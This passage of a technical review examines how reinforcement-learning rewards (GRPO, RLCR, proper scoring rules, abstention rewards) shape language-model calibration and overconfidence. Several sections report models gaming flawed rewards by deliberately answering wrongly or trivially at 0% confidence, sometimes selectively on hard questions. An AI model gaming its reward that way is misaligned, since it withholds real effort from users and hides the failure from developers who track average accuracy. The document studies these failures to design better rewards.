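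The proposition also concerns the probability of a response, which differs from confidence in an answer. If a model spread its probability evenly over a thousand wordings that all end in 42, each wording would have a probability of 0.1%, but the answer 42 would have a probability of 100%. Ma and colleagues define a response's probability as a product over all its tokens. Under that definition, the 0.98 they report after GRPO would require an average token probability of about 0.99998 in a response of 1,000 tokens. Their figures probably come from some average per token, which the proposition doesn't describe directly. The proposition also has no bearing on a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is.

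### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a flaw in GRPO that does affect the probabilities a model states. They trained models to forecast events whose outcomes are partly random, such as the results of biological experiments. The model reads a description and gives a probability p̂ that the event will happen. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, log p̂ if the event occurred and log(1 − p̂) if not. This is a proper scoring rule, so training should lead to forecasts that match the true probability p.

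GRPO samples several forecasts for the same event and scores them all against the same outcome. Write r(p̂, 1) for the reward of a forecast if the event happens and r(p̂, 0) if it doesn't, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average reward in each case. The true advantage of a forecast is then

A(p̂) = p · [r(p̂, 1) − μ₁] + (1 − p) · [r(p̂, 0) − μ₀]

If GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, its expected estimate is A(p̂) × (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of forecasts in the group. The factor is the same for every forecast, so the ranking stays correct. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the outcome. Call it σ₁ if the event happens and σ₀ if it doesn't. For large groups, the expected estimate becomes approximately

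p · [r(p̂, 1) − μ₁] / σ₁ + (1 − p) · [r(p̂, 0) − μ₀] / σ₀

Dividing by the spread of the rewards means that the two outcomes no longer count in proportion to how often they occur. When most forecasts are above 50%, this spread is larger if the event doesn't happen (σ₀) than if it does (σ₁), because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability given to the actual outcome gets small. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

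For example, suppose the true probability is 70% and the model forecasts 60%, 70% and 80% equally often. Then σ₁ is about 0.12 and σ₀ is about 0.28.

| Forecast | Reward above average if the event happens | Reward above average if it doesn't | Expected advantage, no division | Expected advantage, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.15 | +0.33 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 70% | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
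| 80% | +0.14 | −0.37 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The correct forecast of 70% has the highest advantage without the division, but 80% has a much higher one with it. As the model moves towards higher forecasts, σ₀ grows further relative to σ₁ and the distortion gets worse. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this for an event with a true probability of 70%. When the model's forecasts were spread evenly, GRPO estimated the advantages well with or without the division. When they clustered around 70%, the version with division overrated higher forecasts, and the error was larger for a model that was already overconfident.

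They then compared GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the *other* responses in the group. Neither PPO nor RLOO divides by the standard deviation in these tests. The first test used a minimal model that picks a probability from 1% to 99%. Its 10,000 artificial questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. In the second test, the open language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, using data from about 2,000 genes.

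| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

(ECE here compares forecasts with how often the event happened, and AUROC measures how well they separate events that happened from those that didn't.)

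On the artificial data, GRPO gave 99% to every category with a true rate above one half and 1% to every category below it. Removing the division made the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated. All four algorithms were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, with accuracies of about 75% on the artificial data and 67 to 68% on the genes, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also varied the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, but this made almost no difference.

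Bereket and Leskovec make a convincing case, because the derivation predicts the failure and a single change removes it. The gene comparison somewhat disadvantages GRPO, though, because they chose the training step at which the other algorithms did best on validation data and used the same step for GRPO. GRPO's validation reward had started to fall much earlier, so stopping sooner would presumably have given a less extreme model. They trained models only with the logarithmic reward. For the Brier score, they calculated the advantages and found the same bias.

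*Uncalibrated Reasoning* shows that a reward designed to produce calibrated forecasts can fail because of one step in the algorithm, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Ma and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RLVR damages calibration, but its reward depends on the stated probability, so it isn't evidence about a correctness-only reward. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to questions with a fixed right answer, where a group can contain both right and wrong responses, with all their rewards divided by the same standard deviation. The distortion should return when a group is all right or all wrong, because a confident model's Brier scores vary much more in the all-wrong groups. Damani and colleagues left out the division in their experiments, so this flaw can't explain their results.

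### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

The next mechanism arises because a reasoning model writes its answer after its reasoning, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of an answer given the question alone is an average over all the lines of reasoning that the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

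The token probabilities of a final answer measure only how likely that answer is given the reasoning before it. Suppose a model reasons about a question ten times, reaches 42 six times and 41 four times, and gives its final answer a token probability of 99% each time. Its average confidence is 99%, although no answer comes up more than 60% of the time. If 42 is right, the model is overconfident by 39 points. The token probabilities miss the uncertainty over which line of reasoning the model will follow, because it has already followed one by the time it writes the answer.

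Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured when reasoning models settle on an answer. At the end of each reasoning step, they checked which answer the model would give and with what probability. In several families of models, they found a sharp transition, often within a single step, from passing guesses to a stable answer with high confidence. The transition came well before the end of the reasoning, and later steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. They trained probes to detect the transition from the model's internal activations. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance, which suggests that much of the later text did not contribute to the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) takes a similar approach, counting how often the predicted answer changes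 during the reasoning and how many tokens follow the decision.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes an account of why a longer chain of thought might also raise *stated* confidence. In this account, a language model draws an initial hypothesis from what it already tends to believe, generates reasoning conditional on that hypothesis, and then gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the reasoning. Text that contradicts the hypothesis has a low probability, so the reasoning mostly supports the hypothesis, and the model bases its confidence on one-sided evidence. This would fit Mei and colleagues' finding that more reasoning raised confidence on questions that a model got wrong at every setting. But the account is idealized, and it assumes rather than shows that the reasoning rarely departs from the initial hypothesis. The passing guesses that Scalena and colleagues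 observed before the transition suggest that models do consider alternatives, at least for a while.

Two other findings limit what early commitment can explain. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can predict from the first few reasoning tokens whether the model will solve the problem, even after controlling for difficulty. The model's activations therefore already contain information about how likely it is to be right, and a near-certain answer token does not show that this information is absent. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) finds, on two sets of science questions, that longer reasoning goes with both lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. If reasoning only made a model surer of its first idea, stated confidence should have risen with length. The drop in confidence did not fully offset the drop in accuracy, since the smaller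 models had somewhat higher ECE once their reasoning passed 10,000 tokens.

A model's stated confidence can evidently change while its answer stays the same, which may explain why Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improves as a reasoning model keeps thinking. Any model that reasons in writing before it answers can commit to an answer early, even without a correctness reward. RLVR could strengthen this tendency by rewarding reasoning that reaches a definite answer, but showing this would require comparing the same model before and after training.

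### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Before RLVR became common, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such reward models are biased towards confidence.

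One experiment used pairs of a better and a worse response from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each response was given an extra line stating a confidence from 0 to 10, with the number drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were identical except for this number, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers. A language model trained against such a reward can raise its score by stating higher confidence, regardless of the quality of its answer.

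Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections to PPO training. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They fine-tune it on the same kind of pairs so that it prefers high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model as it is and changes how training uses the score. It removes the confidence statement, has the reward model score the remaining text as r̂, and then computes

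r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and w is 2. Take a response that scores 1 when the average is 0. A confidence of 0.9 raises its reward to 1.8, and a confidence of 0.2 lowers it to 0.4. For a response that scores −1, the rewards are −1.8 and −0.4, so low confidence now pays.

They trained two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 20,000 prompts and tested them on six sets of questions. These are the simple averages over the six sets for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first:

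| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in this comparison it lowered ECE slightly, with decreases on four of the six sets. The third row tests their explanation better because a quarter of the single-turn prompts in that run asked for a confidence, so the uncorrected reward model could directly influence the stated number. ECE rose above its starting value on five of the six sets, and AUROC fell to 0.51, close to chance. The reward model's bias therefore worsens calibration, as they claim, provided that the language model states its confidence during training.

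Both corrections reduced ECE and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary PPO, but they did little for discrimination, with AUROC staying at about its level before RLHF. This is not very surprising, because neither method trains the model to report a probability. PPO-M teaches only that high confidence is better than low for good responses and worse for bad ones. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in s, so the best policy is to state full confidence when the response is likely to score above average and zero confidence otherwise. Both methods also rely on the reward model's assessment of a response, without checking whether the answer is correct.

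RLVR has no such reward model, so this bias can't affect training at that stage. But if a model went through RLHF first, the bias can leave it inclined to state high confidence when RLVR begins.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Concentration and early commitment explain high token probabilities, but they explain the confidence number a model writes only under further assumptions. Reward model bias and the division in GRPO explain stated confidence directly when the reward depends on it. The guessing incentive explains why a model gives wrong answers without hedging, but not why it states a particular confidence number.

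This leaves a gap at the case that matters most here, a model trained only for correctness that claims to be 100% sure. If the model writes its confidence c after its answer y, the reward is already settled by then. The average push on the confidence tokens is

E[A(y) · ∇ log π(c | x, y)] = 0

because, for any given answer, every number the model might write gets the same advantage A(y), and making one number more likely makes the others less likely by the same total amount. Random fluctuations can still move the numbers, but a correctness reward doesn't push them up. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues, the correctness-only models did not even state a confidence until after training.

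The high confidence numbers must then be either a habit from earlier training or a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. RLVR may produce such a side effect by teaching a model to go straight to a definite answer, which would leave few signs of doubt in its reasoning for it to draw on when asked for its confidence. The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues is consistent with this, since removing the detours from a model's reasoning made its stated confidence much less accurate. But the side effect is evidently not uniform. In the GRPO run of Ma and colleagues, overconfidence rose when measured by token probabilities and fell when measured by stated numbers.

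## What reward makes honest confidence the best strategy?

A reward for correctness alone does not train the confidence that a model states after its answer. The reward must also depend on that confidence, and honesty is the best strategy only if the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the model's probability p of being right, whatever p is. A reward that adds q points for a right answer and subtracts q points for a wrong one does not meet this condition. Its average is pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q, so a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the most reward by stating 100%, and a model with a 40% chance gets the most by stating 0%. The PPO-C reward of Leng and colleagues has the same defect.

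### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Write S(q, c) for the penalty on a confidence q when the outcome is c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rule is proper if the expected penalty

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

is lowest at q = p for every p. It is strictly proper if no other q does equally well.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, has the penalty (q − c)². Its expected value is

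p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only honest confidence minimizes the expected loss. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 70%, and 0.21 + 0.3² = 0.30 if it states 100%.

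The logarithmic score has the penalty −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is strictly proper too, and its lowest expected penalty is the entropy of p:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The Brier and log scoring rules differ most at extreme confidence levels. For a wrong answer given with 99% confidence, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. At 100% confidence, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite.

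### Why calibration alone is not enough

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by reporting a confidence q equal to the probability p that its answer is correct, but a model that writes its own answers also influences p. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, an honest model earns −p(1 − p) on average. This is zero at both p = 1 and p = 0, so a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns as much as a surely right one given with 100%. On a hard question, the model may have no way to be sure of a right answer, but it can always write nonsense, report 0% confidence and earn 0. An honest attempt with a 63% chance of success earns less, about −0.23 on average.

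Damani and colleagues continued training their finished RLVR version of Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier score alone as the reward, applying the updates to the whole response. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 63.0% to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned it a perfect Brier score and ECE. In their staged version, which updated only the uncertainty analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0%. They modelled these tests on SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt, two earlier methods that reward calibration alone.

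The collapse also occurs with another model and with a scoring rule other than the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. With either scoring rule as the only reward, accuracy ended at or very near zero on all four datasets.

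### Adding a reward for correctness

RLCR adds 1 point for a right answer to the negative Brier score. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². The expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

This line gives both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove. For any answer, the best confidence is q = p. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate error at 0% confidence still earns 0, but an honest attempt with any chance of success now earns more on average.

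The same construction with the log score gives an honest model p − H(p), which behaves very differently.

| Chance of being right (p) | Correctness only: p | Brier score only: −p(1 − p) | RLCR: p² | Correctness with log score: p − H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
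| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward until its chance of success, p, reaches about 0.65. Below that point, a model does better by deliberately answering incorrectly and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. The expected reward for an honest attempt is lowest at p ≈ 0.27, so a model with a smaller chance of success would earn less if its honest answers became slightly more accurate.

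### How large the correctness reward has to be

Suppose a right answer earns λ points instead of 1. An honest model's expected reward is then

W(p) = λp − p · S(p, 1) − (1 − p) · S(p, 0)

Stating q = p already minimizes the expected penalty, so a tiny change in the stated number makes no difference to first order. Only the direct effect of a change in p remains:

W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

At any given confidence p, a correct answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so the smallest λ that works for every p is 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ works for every p. Damani and colleagues conclude that any bounded proper scoring rule works with a large enough correctness reward.

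Boundedness is sufficient but not necessary to ensure that a model never gains from a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues consider any pair of rewards, f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. They prove that a proper pair, with f never falling and g never rising as q grows, has this property exactly when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at confidences close to zero. RLCR meets this condition because both answers earn 0 at 0% confidence. If the Brier penalty counts double, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1 while a wrong one earns 0, so a model reporting that confidence earns more by being wrong.

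The log score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Its unlimited penalty for confident errors does no harm. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues propose gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 100% confidence still receives an infinite penalty, but right and wrong answers both receive 0 at zero confidence, and the expected reward for honest confidence always rises with p, the probability of being right.

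These theorems assume one answer that a checker marks as wholly right or wholly wrong. If the checker makes mistakes, the best confidence is the probability that the checker accepts the answer. The theorems also identify the best strategy without showing that training will find it.

RLCR only just meets the condition, so it gives a weaker incentive than RLVR to improve accuracy on hard questions. This is calculated from the formula, not shown by experiment. Raising a model's chance of success, p, from 5% to 10% adds 0.10² − 0.05² = 0.0075 to its honest reward under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. Raising p from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925, again compared with 0.05. RLCR's incentive is weaker than RLVR's when p is below one half and stronger when p is above it.

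The weakness may not show at the start of training. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. If a model begins by stating 90% on nearly everything, the difference is 1.8, almost twice that under RLVR. It shrinks only as the model learns to state low confidence on hard questions, and reaches zero at a stated confidence of 0%. A smaller weight on the Brier score would help. With half the weight, q = p is still the best report, but the honest reward is (p + p²)/2, so the step from 5% to 10% adds 0.029. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* likewise concludes that correctness must have a larger weight than the scoring rule, whereas RLCR weights them equally.

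### Does the log score fail in practice?

Damani and colleagues built a small task in which honest attempts are usually uncertain. Each question has five options with hidden probabilities. The prompt shows zero to five random draws, and the model must predict the next one and state its confidence. It may instead answer −1, which is never right, with 0% confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of these questions, once with the Brier score and once with the log score, adding the correctness reward both times.

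The Brier version got 34.4% of questions right, with an ECE of 0.02. The log version answered −1 with 0% confidence on nearly every question, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. This follows from the reward formulas. An answer with a 34.4% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of about 0.12 under RLCR and −0.30 with the log score, while a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 under both.

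On HotpotQA the same log reward did not lead to a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version, and ECE was 0.07 against 0.03. Damani and colleagues found no sign of deliberate errors and suggest that such errors depend on the data and the size of the model. However, HotpotQA was a milder test than the five-arm task, whose prompt explicitly offered the losing answer, so the model didn't have to discover it. Two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions lacked at least one of the two necessary paragraphs, but the test questions all included both. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles questions where giving up is most advantageous.

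Tan and colleagues did find that a model made deliberate errors on ordinary datasets. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The datasets were HotpotQA-Modified, their version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random from each question, and DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
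|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log penalty | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| q if right, q + ln(1 − q) if wrong | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |

With a double Brier penalty, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5. The model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, which suggests that it gave up selectively. Near the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The log reward, which has a higher break-even point of 0.65, did more damage. A developer who watched only average accuracy might miss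 such a selective failure, especially if the model was also improving on easier questions.

A faulty reward doesn't always have this effect, though. On the original HotpotQA, the log reward lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 64.7%. On Big-Math, an easier set of mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on easy questions, 5.6 on medium ones and 4.8 on hard ones. This agrees with what Damani and colleagues saw. Reducing the weight of the log penalty to 0.19 also prevented the failure, because a deliberate error then increases the expected reward only when p is below about 1.3%.

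A reward can have the right optimum and still train a model badly. In theory, the reward in the last row of the table never favours a deliberate error, but training with it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

### Rewards for abstaining

Instead of asking for a number, a developer can let the model decline to answer and give that choice a reward of its own. Answering is better than abstaining when

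p · R(right) + (1 − p) · R(wrong) > R(abstain)

or, solved for p, when

p > [R(abstain) − R(wrong)] / [R(right) − R(wrong)]

Under RLVR, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so the model should always guess. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for tests that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, which makes this threshold exactly t. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this kind of scoring to Chow and points out that varying the threshold from 0 up to 1 covers every possible set of the three payoffs, apart from differences of scale.

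A fixed threshold teaches a model only to tell whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it should answer whether its chance is 51% or 99%, and the reward doesn't depend on whether it can tell these apart. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. They then told it never to abstain and measured its confidence on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with RLCR, but its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.37 for RLVR and 0.03 for RLCR. Its AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for RLVR, so it had learned something about which answers were doubtful. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, because it tests the model's confidence, which training never rewarded, and doesn't measure how well the model abstains.

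Abstention can also stop a model from learning. Suppose it has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly and earns 0.5 for abstaining. GRPO will make abstention more likely, since guessing earns only 0.2 on average. Once every response in the group abstains, all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, and there are no answers to check. Even if the model later becomes able to solve the question, that group gives it no signal to try again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses such collapses under rewards that penalize errors, and calls its results "the dynamical caveat" to the approach of Kalai and colleagues. Under RLCR the model always gives an answer, so the checker still provides information when confidence is low.

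### Averaging over every threshold

People differ in how much risk of error they accept, so a single threshold suits only some of them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one model that could follow any threshold t a user chooses, an ability they call behavioral calibration. They first drew t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question, put it in the prompt, and used the rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t).

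This didn't work when Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024. The threshold t hardly affected how often the model abstained. It declined too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues blame noisy training, but the size of the penalties may be part of the reason. A wrong answer at t = 0.99 loses 99 points, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite, so a few questions could dominate an update.

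They had the model state a confidence q and applied a fixed rule under which it answers if q is at least t and abstains otherwise. They also rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which is still more than abstaining earns only when p is above t. All the rewards now lie between −1 and 1.

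The training reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For thresholds up to q the response counts as an answer, and for those above q it counts as an abstention:

Right answer: q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = 2q − q²

Wrong answer: −q + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². The derivation gives another reason why honesty is the best strategy. Overstating confidence means answering at some thresholds where abstaining would earn more, and understating it means abstaining at some thresholds where answering would earn more. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that every reward that passes their test is a weighted average over abstention thresholds, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers.

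Giving some thresholds more weight changes the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues also tried weights concentrated near 0 and 1, which suit users who want either a guess every time or almost no errors. These weights produce a log score, with confidence clipped between a small number ε and 1 − ε. At confidence ε, right and wrong answers both earn 0, which removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. With ε = 1/203, this score matches the log reward with weight 0.19 that preserved accuracy for Tan and colleagues, apart from a constant.

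Wu and colleagues compared these rewards with a confidence estimate that PPO produces anyway. PPO's second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward by minimizing squared error. If the reward is correctness, its prediction at the last token is an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. These are the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, where smoothed ECE is a version of ECE without bins:

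| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training, stated | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| PPO with correctness reward, stated | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| All thresholds equally weighted, stated | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Clipped log score, stated | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| PPO critic | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5, stated | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

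Training on the averaged reward greatly improved calibration, and it made the 4-billion-parameter model better than GPT-5 at ranking its own answers, though not better calibrated. GPT-5 was only asked for its confidence, while the small model had been trained on mathematics for this purpose. The apparent gain in accuracy over ordinary PPO is weak evidence because it was measured on only 100 problems. The model with the critic, which needs no special reward, also scored 2.6 points above ordinary PPO.

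The critic was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME but did poorly on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where its smoothed ECE was 0.67. The equally weighted reward reduced smoothed ECE on SimpleQA from 0.82 before training to 0.46. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but clearly worse than Grok-4's 0.31, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. Only 5.8% of the small model's answers were right, so most of its remaining error must be overconfidence.

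The method can also be applied to the separate steps of a solution, with the model stating a confidence for each one. The checker marks only the final answer, so the step confidences have to be combined into one number before the reward is computed. Multiplying them lets a model remain overconfident about each step: ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which may be about right for the whole solution even if every step's number is too high. If the minimum is used instead, the model has to give at least one step 11% to reach the same overall confidence. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

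*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared behavioral calibration with RLCR as baselines for a new method. It used a version of behavioral calibration that combines confidence statements from throughout the reasoning. After training on mathematics, the two baselines had nearly the same accuracy on mathematics tests. RLCR had slightly lower ECE, at 0.22 against 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.16 against 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 against 0.71 for Qwen3-8B. If both runs used the Brier form of the reward, these gaps would have to come from how the model gives its confidence, or from chance.

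## How are answers and confidence trained together in practice?

Damani and colleagues turned an ordinary RLVR run into RLCR by changing both the reward and the prompt, so that the model writes an analysis and a confidence level after its answer.

### One run, from prompt to update

The run starts from Qwen2.5-7B Base. The model is prompted to write four things in this order: its reasoning, its final answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Because the model writes its confidence last, it can base that number on the answer and the analysis, but the number can't affect the answer.

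The HotpotQA prompt gives detailed guidelines for the analysis. The model should name specific doubts, such as an ambiguous step or another approach that might lead to a different answer, and shouldn't try to repair the solution. It may also write that it can't find any more doubts. The mathematics prompt is shorter because Damani and colleagues found no further benefit from the long version there.

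The model generates 32 responses to each question. A program extracts the answer and the confidence q, checks the answer, and gives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. Responses that contain all four parts in the correct order also get a format reward, which has the same weight as the calibration reward. If every response in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the advantages.

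Suppose, for simplicity, that a group has only four responses, all in the right format. Their average RLCR reward is 0.18, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages below. The last column gives the advantages under RLVR. Neither set of advantages is divided by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Confidence | RLCR reward | RLCR advantage | RLVR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | +0.81 | +0.50 |
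| Right | 40% | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.3² = −0.09 | −0.27 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.9² = −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.50 |

The update makes the whole second response more likely, including its 40% confidence, even though a higher number would have received a higher reward. The model learns to state its confidence more accurately from the differences between responses. Among the right answers, the update reinforces 90% more strongly than 40%, and among the wrong ones it discourages 90% much more than 30%. Over many questions, the balance between these effects depends on how often answers of that kind are right.

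If all four answers had been wrong, with the same confidences, every RLVR advantage would be zero. The RLCR advantages would be about −0.34 for the two responses at 90%, +0.31 for the one at 40% and +0.38 for the one at 30%. The model can therefore learn to be less confident on questions it never gets right. As a side effect, the update reinforces the wrong answers in the two less confident responses.

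In the HotpotQA run, the model saw each of the 20,000 training questions once and generated 32 responses to each, or 640,000 in total. If the reported batch size of 2,048 counts responses, each update used 64 questions and the run took a little over 300 updates. The correctness and Brier rewards both rose smoothly during training, while the responses gradually became longer.

### Why RLCR leaves out the division

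Damani and colleagues took the idea of not dividing by the standard deviation from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market, with the negative Brier score as the reward. They too say that dividing by the standard deviation encourages overconfidence.

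Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort RLCR rewards. Suppose four responses are all right, with confidences of 90, 92, 94 and 96%. Their rewards differ by less than 0.01, and the 96% response has an advantage of only +0.004 without the division but +1.20 with it. In the mixed group above, the division changes the advantage of the wrong answer at 90% only from −0.99 to −1.43. A trivial difference in confidence between right answers would then affect the model almost as much as a serious error.

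With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts by Turtel and colleagues' model were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, but the drop is consistent with the bias that Bereket and Leskovec derived and measured. Removing the division also made some of the model's responses mix Chinese with English or break down into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for such text and trained on a larger dataset, after which 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

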